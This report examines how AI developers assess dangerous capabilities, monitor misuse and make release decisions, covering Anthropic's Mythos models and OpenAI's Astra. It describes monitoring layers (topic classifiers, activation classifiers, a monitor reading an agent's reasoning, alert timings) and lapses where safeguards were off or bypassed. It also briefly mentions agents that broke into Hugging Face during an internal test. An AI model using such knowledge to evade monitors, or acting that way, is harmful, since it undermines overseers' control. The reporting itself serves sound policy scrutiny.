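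METR's other main objection was that the survey's question was too narrow. AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers, for example if it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that danger would appear in AI research earlier than in other fields. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also recommended looking for earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency.

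METR still agreed with Anthropic because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests had found limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of research. METR (2026) had relied on similar evidence in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage by the same model. This is good evidence, but much of it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. To the extent that the finding depends on months of public use, releasing the model was part of testing it.

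Later events support METR's concern about the method more than they contradict the February conclusion. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low instead of very low and expressed less confidence than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported that the company was seeing signs of acceleration. Anthropic's August report included a more graded measure of how well models can substitute for its researchers. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and a stronger model kept for internal use scored 62.8%. Scores like these can show that a model is approaching the threshold, which a yes-or-no survey cannot do.

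### Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's automated tests offered little support for this conclusion. In a test that involved designing RNA sequences, the model beat at least three-quarters of 57 skilled human participants, and one of its eight attempts at the prediction part of the task beat the top participant. The model also did better than a specialised protein model at predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly.

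OpenAI tested Astra with a related virus-shell test from the same company and reached the opposite result. Astra scored 0.528, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600 but far above the 0.288 scored by the same protein model. Anthropic sets its threshold at the protein model's score. The two tests use different data and scoring, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but a model can evidently pass or fail depending on where its developer sets the threshold.

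Anthropic treats such tests as necessary but not sufficient, and based its decision on what experts saw when they worked with the model. The experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert), and none of them gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0.

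Anthropic identified four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. It showed poor strategic judgement, presenting optimistic plans until someone challenged them. It sometimes misstated published findings. It also confidently gave figures that turned out to be guesses. The threshold describes a team without a leading specialist. Such a team lacks the person most likely to notice these mistakes, so the model cannot fill the gap by itself.

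This is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic also published evidence against it. In a defensive exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The teams with plant disease specialists scored only slightly higher than those with general microbiologists, and the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Of the nine participants who gave a view, seven thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The model had largely closed the gap between generalists and ordinary specialists, though the threshold concerns the world's leading specialists.

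Anthropic also acknowledged uncertainty about its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold. Most of the experts used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, whose weaknesses may have been more pronounced than those of the finished model. In June, Anthropic called the same conclusion about the previous model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than for its earlier models. It still added safeguards to both models that restrict some dual-use biology research.

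Independent reviewers who studied the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below the threshold. They objected mainly that the finding depended on the subjective ratings of a few people, possibly fewer than ten. With only three chemists, one of whom found the model useless and two of whom found it expert, it is hard to say how good the model is at chemistry. A small panel can also miss a capability that appears only sometimes. If ten experts each worked through one scenario and none saw a world-leading insight, such insights could still appear in up to 26% of scenarios.

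The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in the RNA test, estimating that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic's results make this plausible. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it reports on eight earlier attempts, a 24-hour limit instead of two hours, and twice as much text to work with. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the reports rather than the extra time and text. The objection only slightly weakens the overall finding, because Anthropic did not rely on a low score in this test.

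The reviewers made two further complaints about the process. Outside experts took part in Anthropic's biological and chemical tests, but the company reported no outside assessment of the conclusion it drew from them. The reviewers also found no new automated test for this threshold since late May, and worried that slow expert panels would not keep up with faster releases. Anthropic can reply that automated tests miss the kind of judgement the threshold is about. Both points are fair, and together they mean that the evidence Anthropic trusts most is also the slowest to collect and the hardest for others to repeat.

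Mowshowitz has a different concern, which is that Anthropic narrowed the threshold to replacing scarce human experts when it rewrote the definition earlier in 2026. Evidence that a model cannot replace an expert would not rule out that it could help with a novel weapon in some other way.

### Should there be warning levels below the threshold?

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post from June 2026, argues that AI biorisk thresholds are biased towards "not crossed". No responsible company will test whether its model can take someone all the way to a working biological weapon, so evidence that a model has crossed the threshold is always incomplete. The company can then conclude that the model has not crossed it by pointing to a single missing or uncertain step. A company can do this in good faith, and the post uses Mythos 5 as its example because Anthropic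 added protections for that model that no rule required.

The post proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding earlier warning levels, each tied to a specific obstacle and to something developers can measure. A level might depend on how quickly people finish a task with the model's help, or on how much an expert has to correct. A company would say in advance which result triggers which protection. Partial evidence would count in favour of more protection, and a company that didn't want to add it would have to explain why.

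Anthropic already has much of what it would need to tie safeguards to test results. It sets thresholds for "notable capability" on its biology tests, and Mythos 5.1 passed several of them, but passing one does not oblige the company to do anything. It also counts critical errors in the virology protocols that people write with its models. It could, for instance, promise broader safeguards once the average number of errors fell below five, as it did with Mythos Preview, which averaged 4.3.

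In the same example, a chance difference of about one error could push a model across a line drawn at five. Earlier triggers mean more false alarms, which would mostly affect biologists doing legitimate work. Warning levels would also have the same problems as the tests they are based on, including saturation, and someone would still have to decide where to set each level, which the post's author does not claim the expertise to do.

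Even so, the proposal would improve on the present arrangement, in which each company decides for itself whether to add protections in the grey area. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model technically falls short of the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have made good release decisions so far, but wants them to honour thresholds even when that seems pointless. Companies may find it easier to honour a warning level that only widens safeguards than a red line that could stop a release.

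## What can be detected once a model is in use?

Testers mostly find the abilities they thought to look for, because they choose which tasks to give a model. Once the model is in use, some users find uses that nobody planned for, and a few try to cause harm. As Anthropic argues in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on eight months of misuse, tests of biological ability cannot show whether anyone would use that ability to develop a weapon.

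Users also combine a model with other software in ways that change what it can do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. One espionage group scored 100, although it used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had connected Claude to ordinary security tools and let it carry out most of an attack with little human direction. Testing each technique separately would probably not have revealed this.

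### Capabilities and attempts

A developer can detect an attempt at misuse without learning whether the model has the dangerous capability the user wants. If someone asks for help with a weapon and the model refuses, the developer learns something about the user but almost nothing about whether the model could have helped.

When the model does help, the developer can learn about both. An Anthropic report describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, with at least two undergraduate members, that used Claude to search the software of network equipment for unknown flaws. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, though some may not be real. Apart from one case unrelated to hacking, the misuse in the report involved models weaker than the Mythos class, so the group's work is evidence of what a less capable model can do when determined people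 spend weeks on elicitation.

Failed attempts are harder to interpret. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired it, and returned within hours to ask why the test had failed. Either the software or the hardware may have been at fault, and Anthropic could see only part of the programme.

Testers can also use these attempts to decide what to test. In the hacking study, the strongest marker of a high-risk user was using Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into. The 54 accounts that did this, out of 832, had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Technical skill and the number of techniques used were weak predictors. A tester with limited time might therefore learn more from a task set inside a compromised network than from another test of writing malicious code.

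Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They studied only accounts that Anthropic had caught and knew enough about to classify, so the percentages do not describe attackers in general.

### One conversation with Astra

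OpenAI has published an outline of how it monitors Astra. One of its examples of dual-use help that it restricts is troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. If a user asks for this help, Astra may refuse, because OpenAI has trained it to turn down some requests of this kind. The monitors are an additional safeguard in case it answers.

A fast topic classifier checks whether the messages concern biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. It identifies only the subject, so it would flag a harmless question about viruses as readily as a dangerous one. A conversation about holiday plans would normally get no further checks, but this one goes on to a closer check.

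For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on Astra's *activations*, the internal signals the model produces as it generates text. When the classifiers find a pattern suggesting that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the output to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the content is harmless, the output resumes. OpenAI must train separate classifiers for each model because the patterns differ.

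A slower reasoning model, which OpenAI has trained to apply its policy, does the closer check. This model decides which category of threat the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks the answer if the category is high-risk. It has to tell apart answers that the topic classifier treats alike, such as a textbook explanation of how viruses spread and detailed help with growing a virus.

OpenAI can block an answer without knowing whether the user is dangerous. If an account reaches a certain level of risk, OpenAI may review it in more depth, automatically and sometimes by hand, for signs such as repeated attempts to get practical instructions. It can then monitor the account more closely, block a wider range of requests, or suspend or ban the user. The person with the virus experiment may well be a legitimate scientist, so OpenAI can also suggest applying for trusted access.

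Account review matters because a harmful project can consist of steps that are each acceptable. OpenAI's threat model includes people who spread such steps over several sessions, accounts and tools, so no single conversation contains the whole project.

OpenAI is less worried about a single biological answer getting past one layer of protection, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. Mowshowitz disputes a similar assumption in Anthropic's August risk report, arguing that someone stuck at one step might need only one good answer. Who is right probably depends on the attacker. The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial got stuck in many places, which fits OpenAI's view, but Mowshowitz's argument fits a skilled team that lacks one piece of knowledge.

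A separate monitor looks for harm that Astra might cause by itself. It reads Astra's reasoning and actions as Astra uses tools, and can pause or end a conversation if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. OpenAI warns that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes, because the monitor runs alongside the work instead of approving each step.

### The base-rate problem

Dangerous conversations are so rare that even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. In an invented example, 100 out of 10 million conversations are dangerous. A fast first stage catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it flags 99 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. A slower second stage reviews these and keeps 95% of the dangerous conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, which leaves about 94 dangerous and 100 harmless.

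| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the fast stage | 99 | about 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the slow stage | about 94 | about 100 |

After the fast stage, only about one flagged conversation in a hundred is dangerous. If the developer banned every flagged user at that point, it would ban about 10,000 innocent people to stop 99 dangerous ones. After the slow stage, nearly half of the flagged conversations are dangerous, and a team of people could read all 194.

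Used alone on all 10 million conversations, the slow stage would catch 95 dangerous ones but wrongly flag about 100,000 others, and a large model would have to read every conversation. With the fast stage added, the system is cheaper to run and wrongly flags fewer conversations, but it misses one more dangerous one.

The example is optimistic about the slow stage, because the harmless conversations that reach it already looked suspicious, such as those of vaccine researchers, and are unusually hard to clear. If the slow stage wrongly kept 10% of them, there would be 1,000 false alarms, and only about 9% of the conversations it kept would be dangerous. A developer also doesn't know how many conversations are dangerous. If there were 10 instead of 100, the original system would produce about 9 true alarms and the same 100 false ones.

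SecureBio's test of Astra's biological safeguards shows that real figures can be far from these. According to OpenAI, the protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. This false alarm rate would be much lower across all of Astra's traffic, since most conversations have nothing to do with biology, but a biologist would notice the refusals.

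### What false alarms and monitoring cost

Anthropic accepted a very high rate of false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, in June 2026. It redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while the company refined its classifiers.

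In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

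A fall that large suggests that most of the original blocks had been false alarms. The broad classifier was a poor tool compared with a precise one, but it let everyone outside biology use the model sooner than if the release had been held back.

Delay is usually a smaller problem. In the worked example, only about one conversation in a thousand waits for the slow stage. But a paused answer can interrupt an agent during a long task, and a scientist whose requests the system keeps blocking may wait much longer for a company to approve special access.

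The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Software scans every conversation, and employees may read some of those it flags. Some customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations. OpenAI says that, partly because of such commitments, it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Having fewer records also makes it harder for investigators to establish whether several odd requests are connected. Anthropic found that some of the people it investigated had abused such agreements. It concludes that offering advanced biological abilities safely will require keeping at least some data and checking who the users are and where they work. That is a reasonable conclusion about biology, but it means that scientists would have to trust a private company with their confidential work.

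*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story on WDBO, includes a broader objection from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University. He finds it uncomfortable that companies have to make such value judgments for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

### What monitoring has found

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The figure covers every kind of violation, including using Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, so it provides little information about dangerous capabilities. The September report is more useful because it describes individual cases, which Anthropic chose as the most notable and novel it had found.

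Five of them concern biology. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries. The cases differ in how well the classifiers worked:

- In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.
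- Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because classifiers on the stronger models block such work, the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest, which gave mostly clerical help.
- Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, because the application focused on weakening the virus.
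- Two researchers redesigned venoms and toxins, with mainly medical aims. Their work went ahead largely unimpeded, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts working on new molecules.

In three of the five biological cases, the model gave substantial help and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards. WDBO's report that Anthropic blocked each malicious activity it identified is therefore too generous if it means the model withheld its help. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request returned within days of being banned, and later redesigned the service to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. One developer's monitoring can therefore push a user towards a competitor, although Anthropic shared its findings with other AI companies and with governments.

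The last two cases show the limits of classifiers most clearly. A drug researcher and a weapons researcher can ask the same question about a toxin, and a classifier given only the question can't tell them apart. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody announces a plan to build a weapon "in a comic book kind of way", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The evidence that worried Anthropic came largely from context, such as a link to a military institute or instructions to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports.

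Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it regards as adversarial, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its interpretation is more restrained than Weber's. It takes the cases as evidence that researchers linked to such states want its models and routinely get round its access controls, but not that Claude has brought a biological attack closer. That seems right. The report cannot show how much misuse Anthropic's monitoring missed.

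### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic switched on stronger biological and chemical protections in May 2025, but for the next eleven months the classifiers central to them did not run on one large part of its traffic.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. The company pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers, and uses the results to improve the models. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the bioweapon filters on their traffic and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review.

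Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of those firms could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat models. The vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations.

After discovering the gap in April 2026, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same system, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of dual-use conversations and no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

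The review is fairly reassuring about the 62 transcripts and less so about the 378 from red-teaming. If none of 30 randomly chosen transcripts is concerning, up to about 9% of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence. Real misuse would also be hardest to recognise in the red-teaming transcripts, since everyone in them is asking for something harmful. Anthropic says that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors. Reading the other 348 transcripts would have been a small task for a company of its size. The result also depends on how many dangerous messages Sonnet 5 missed.

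Anthropic's February risk report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since corrected its risk rating for that period from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) specifies that the correction applies to known chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but because of the incidents in cyber tests that summer.

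The gap caused no known harm, but it was a reason to raise the risk rating because the February rating rested partly on the claim that classifiers kept users from getting dangerous help, which was untrue for about 50,000 people. Anthropic also writes that the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and is troubled by how long such mistakes last. If someone did get past Anthropic's classifiers, Mowshowitz thinks there is a good chance that the person found a route the classifiers did not cover.

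Another failure on the same platforms supports this. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to its models. For about two weeks, that access included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own monitoring had not flagged it.

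Developers put great effort into testing whether their monitors can withstand jailbreaks. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100, a chip widely used for AI. Tests like this measure how well a monitor works where it is running, but not whether it is running everywhere. The lack of alerts doesn't settle this, because a monitor that someone has switched off produces none, and neither does a working one when nothing is wrong. A developer could check coverage by regularly using every route to the model to send harmless messages designed to trigger the classifiers. Anthropic says it disclosed the gap partly to prompt other companies to look for the same problem. According to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable.

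### From a finding to a change

Developers use test results to design a model's safeguards and, as GovAI notes, to refine them later. They have published less about how misuse leads to new tests, limits or threat models.

The clearest example is conventional weapons, where Anthropic found six cases, including the Yemeni rocket group and a Russian team building software for attack drones. It has since added classifiers for explosives and weapons development. Its researchers have also built tests of whether models can locate people from fragments of information and engineer a drone to hit a moving target, and they report that successive models have consistently improved. But no capability threshold in Anthropic's main policy covers these abilities, so a high score would not trigger any action.

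In computer security, Guru and colleagues say that their analysis led Anthropic to update its classifiers to catch the techniques typical of high-risk users. The company is also developing ways to recognise an agent that carries out a whole attack alone, which standard catalogues of hacking techniques do not yet describe. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor partly on conversations that its investigators found by hand. Because of the contractor gap, Anthropic now counts those platforms as a source of risk in one of its threat models.

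The link is much less clear for the biological cases. Anthropic says that it "incorporated our investigative findings" into its safeguards and enforcement, but does not name any test it added or threshold it reconsidered. In May 2026, it banned accounts in at least three of the cases and also narrowed its threshold for novel weapons to models that can replace scarce experts. Anthropic does not connect the two in its account of the cases. An explanation of how they relate would be useful, because several of the scientists were already experts who used Claude to work faster, and the narrower threshold may not capture that kind of help.

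Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how much misuse, or what kind, would make it retest a model or tighten its limits. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk levels, but those levels apply to the user, not the model. In its announcement about Fable 5, Anthropic reports how many fewer requests the new classifier diverts, but not how many dangerous ones it now misses.

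## How does a finding become a decision?

After testing, people inside the company decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, whether its safeguards are good enough, and whether to accept the remaining risk. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes or shares the final decision.

### From report to decision

OpenAI puts the test results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them, such as a weakness in a test. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments, reviews the report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. OpenAI sets a warning mark for each automated test in advance, but it bases the conclusion on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a score above the mark does not by itself determine whether the model has crossed a threshold.

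The group also needs a Safeguards Report for a model that has crossed a threshold. The report lists how the model could cause severe harm, matches each possibility with safeguards, gives evidence that they work, and estimates the residual risk. To show that people cannot misuse the model, OpenAI might argue that it reliably refuses, that monitors would catch an attacker in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI needs a separate argument to address the risk that the model misbehaves on its own, for example that it has no access to anything it could seriously damage.

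One layer of protection is rarely enough. OpenAI reports that when testers used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers and acts against suspicious accounts.

The advisory group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a narrower release. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The advisory group has little independent power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can act without its advice, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster"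 a decision.

The process also depends on having enough people to prepare the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Anthropic now organises its process around *risk reports*, which cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Staff experts draft each report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They must promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Under the 2025 policy, they had to share a release decision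 with both bodies before going ahead.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | A risk report every three to six months, with separate analyses of significantly more capable models |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and usually some trusted outsiders |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
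| Role of the board | Can reverse a decision | Learns of decisions afterwards, but it and the trust must approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk |
| Who can change the policy | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

OpenAI's policy gives its board clearer power over individual releases, while Anthropic's gives its board more control over the policy itself. At both companies, the chief executive who decides on a release is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Employees provide a partial check on these decisions. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations.

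### The possible outcomes

A developer has more choices than releasing a model or withholding it. From the mildest to the most drastic, it can:

- release the model with ordinary protections;
- release it with stronger safeguards;
- release it only to selected users, or block some abilities for everyone else;
- delay the release, or use the model only inside the company;
- withdraw a model that is already on the market;
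- pause the training of this model or of more capable ones;
- delete the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.

Anthropic described the drastic end of this range in its 2025 policy. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company could use temporary ones, such as having a less capable model answer questions in one field. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology questions in June 2026. If temporary safeguards could not control misuse, it would withdraw the model. If it could not protect the weights from theft, it would delete them, and it would pause training of any equally capable model until the company's security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need these last measures rarely.

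OpenAI requires safeguards at different times for its two levels because the danger begins at different times. While a model at the High level is in development, the main danger is theft, so OpenAI requires strong security at that stage and safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level could do severe harm before any customer has access, because someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might attack the systems it runs on. Delaying the release would prevent none of these, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model.

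The High and Critical levels overlap somewhat in practice. A High rating in cybersecurity also calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

### Claude Opus 4 and the "cannot rule out" rule

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep its ordinary protections for a model only if it showed that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold for dangerous capabilities, even after foreseeable improvements in how people used it. Testers had to cover the most likely threat models and provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They also had to show that a realistic attacker could not draw those skills out, and forecast how far results might improve before the next full round of tests. If they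 could not make this case, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections, because the model's result in the trial of bioweapons planning was too close to the company's limit. It therefore applied its ASL-3 protections, named after the third of its "AI Safety Levels". These included safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, such as classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. They also included security for the model's weights that could stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups and most other attackers, though not a state that targeted Anthropic specifically. The company expected this level of security to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. It also had to check that Opus 4 did not need protections even stronger than ASL-3.

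The rule let Anthropic act before it knew whether the model was dangerous. But a company that adopts safeguards because it is unsure about a risk is unlikely to persuade others to follow. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that its uncertainty about biological risk had left it with a weak public case for other companies and governments to act too.

Anthropic also relaxed the security standard in the month it first had to meet it. From 14 May, the standard no longer covered "sophisticated insiders", employees who can access the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. The argument is plausible, but the timing made it easy to suspect that Anthropic had fitted the standard to what it could achieve. Anthropic also had difficulty applying the protections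 it had decided on, and the classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for the next eleven months.

### Claude Mythos Preview and a restriction nobody required

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The company's policy did not require this, as the version that took effect on 2 April had no cyber threshold. However, Anthropic (2026) had just clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate.

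The 2025 policy had come closer to covering the case. It listed cyber operations as an ability to keep assessing, and mentioned tiered access and phased release as possible responses. Williams and Freund point out that the February 2026 rewrite removed the references to cyber operations without explanation. By April, Anthropic was using the kind of restricted access that the 2025 policy had described.

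The decision shows that Anthropic is sometimes more cautious than its policy requires, which is to its credit. But without a threshold, outsiders could not know beforehand what evidence would lead to a restriction or what would end it. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, and in June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. No published rule had specified whether good safeguards, the arrival of comparable models or enough repaired software would justify a public release. Different leaders could also have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking the policy.

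### Astra, from doubt to a Critical finding

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not published an update by 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber concerns.

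Several pauses overlapped that summer, and news reports can make them sound like one:

- After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. This included some of Astra's training.
- From 7 August, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. A significant number of these tasks were still on hold on 18 August.
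- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

The wording of a company's framework can determine whether it has to stop work on a model or only prepare safeguards. OpenAI's framework required a halt at the Critical level, but in August some of Astra's training and testing continued under the stricter controls. This was arguably consistent with the framework, because OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was at that level. When a model only appears likely to cross a threshold, the framework commits OpenAI to start working on safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 rule would have treated the same doubt as if the model had crossed the threshold.

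OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored. Previously, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the riskiest internal work and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. From August, classifiers checked Astra's internal signals at every step whenever it used tools, and passed suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the activity. In the most serious cases, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

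An hour is short compared with the 29 hours Astra needed to find and build a browser attack, but an agent that already has a working attack could do harm much faster. On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards from research to public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

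On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that it had judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. The company had been working on the safeguards for weeks, so the timing is not suspicious in itself. But outsiders did not learn what OpenAI thought a Critical cyber model needed until the day it declared that Astra met those requirements. They also had to wait to see most of the evidence in the system card, which OpenAI promised for the launch.

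OpenAI has since released Astra to the public. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level in any area. It had crossed the lower High level twice before:

- **Biology and chemistry, 2025.** OpenAI announced in June that its models were approaching the High level, and first treated a model as High later that year.
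- **Cybersecurity, February 2026.** Some press accounts date this to GPT-5.6, which was also rated High but was not the first.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, removed that language.

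The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the ASL-3 protections as a firm commitment, but security strong enough to stop theft by a state is now a recommendation for the industry. It also introduces risk reports and a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic still promises to delay models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, but only in two cases. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay its own to make it safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither condition seems likely to hold often. Several companies are close together, so a clear lead is rare, and the second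 condition fails if even one competitor is careless.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective-action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If one careful developer stops while its competitors continue, dangerous models still reach the world, but they come from the companies with the weakest protections. The careful developer also can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence the rest of the industry.

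This argument assumes that competitors would carry on regardless. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but they think a pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger and might have prompted others to act.

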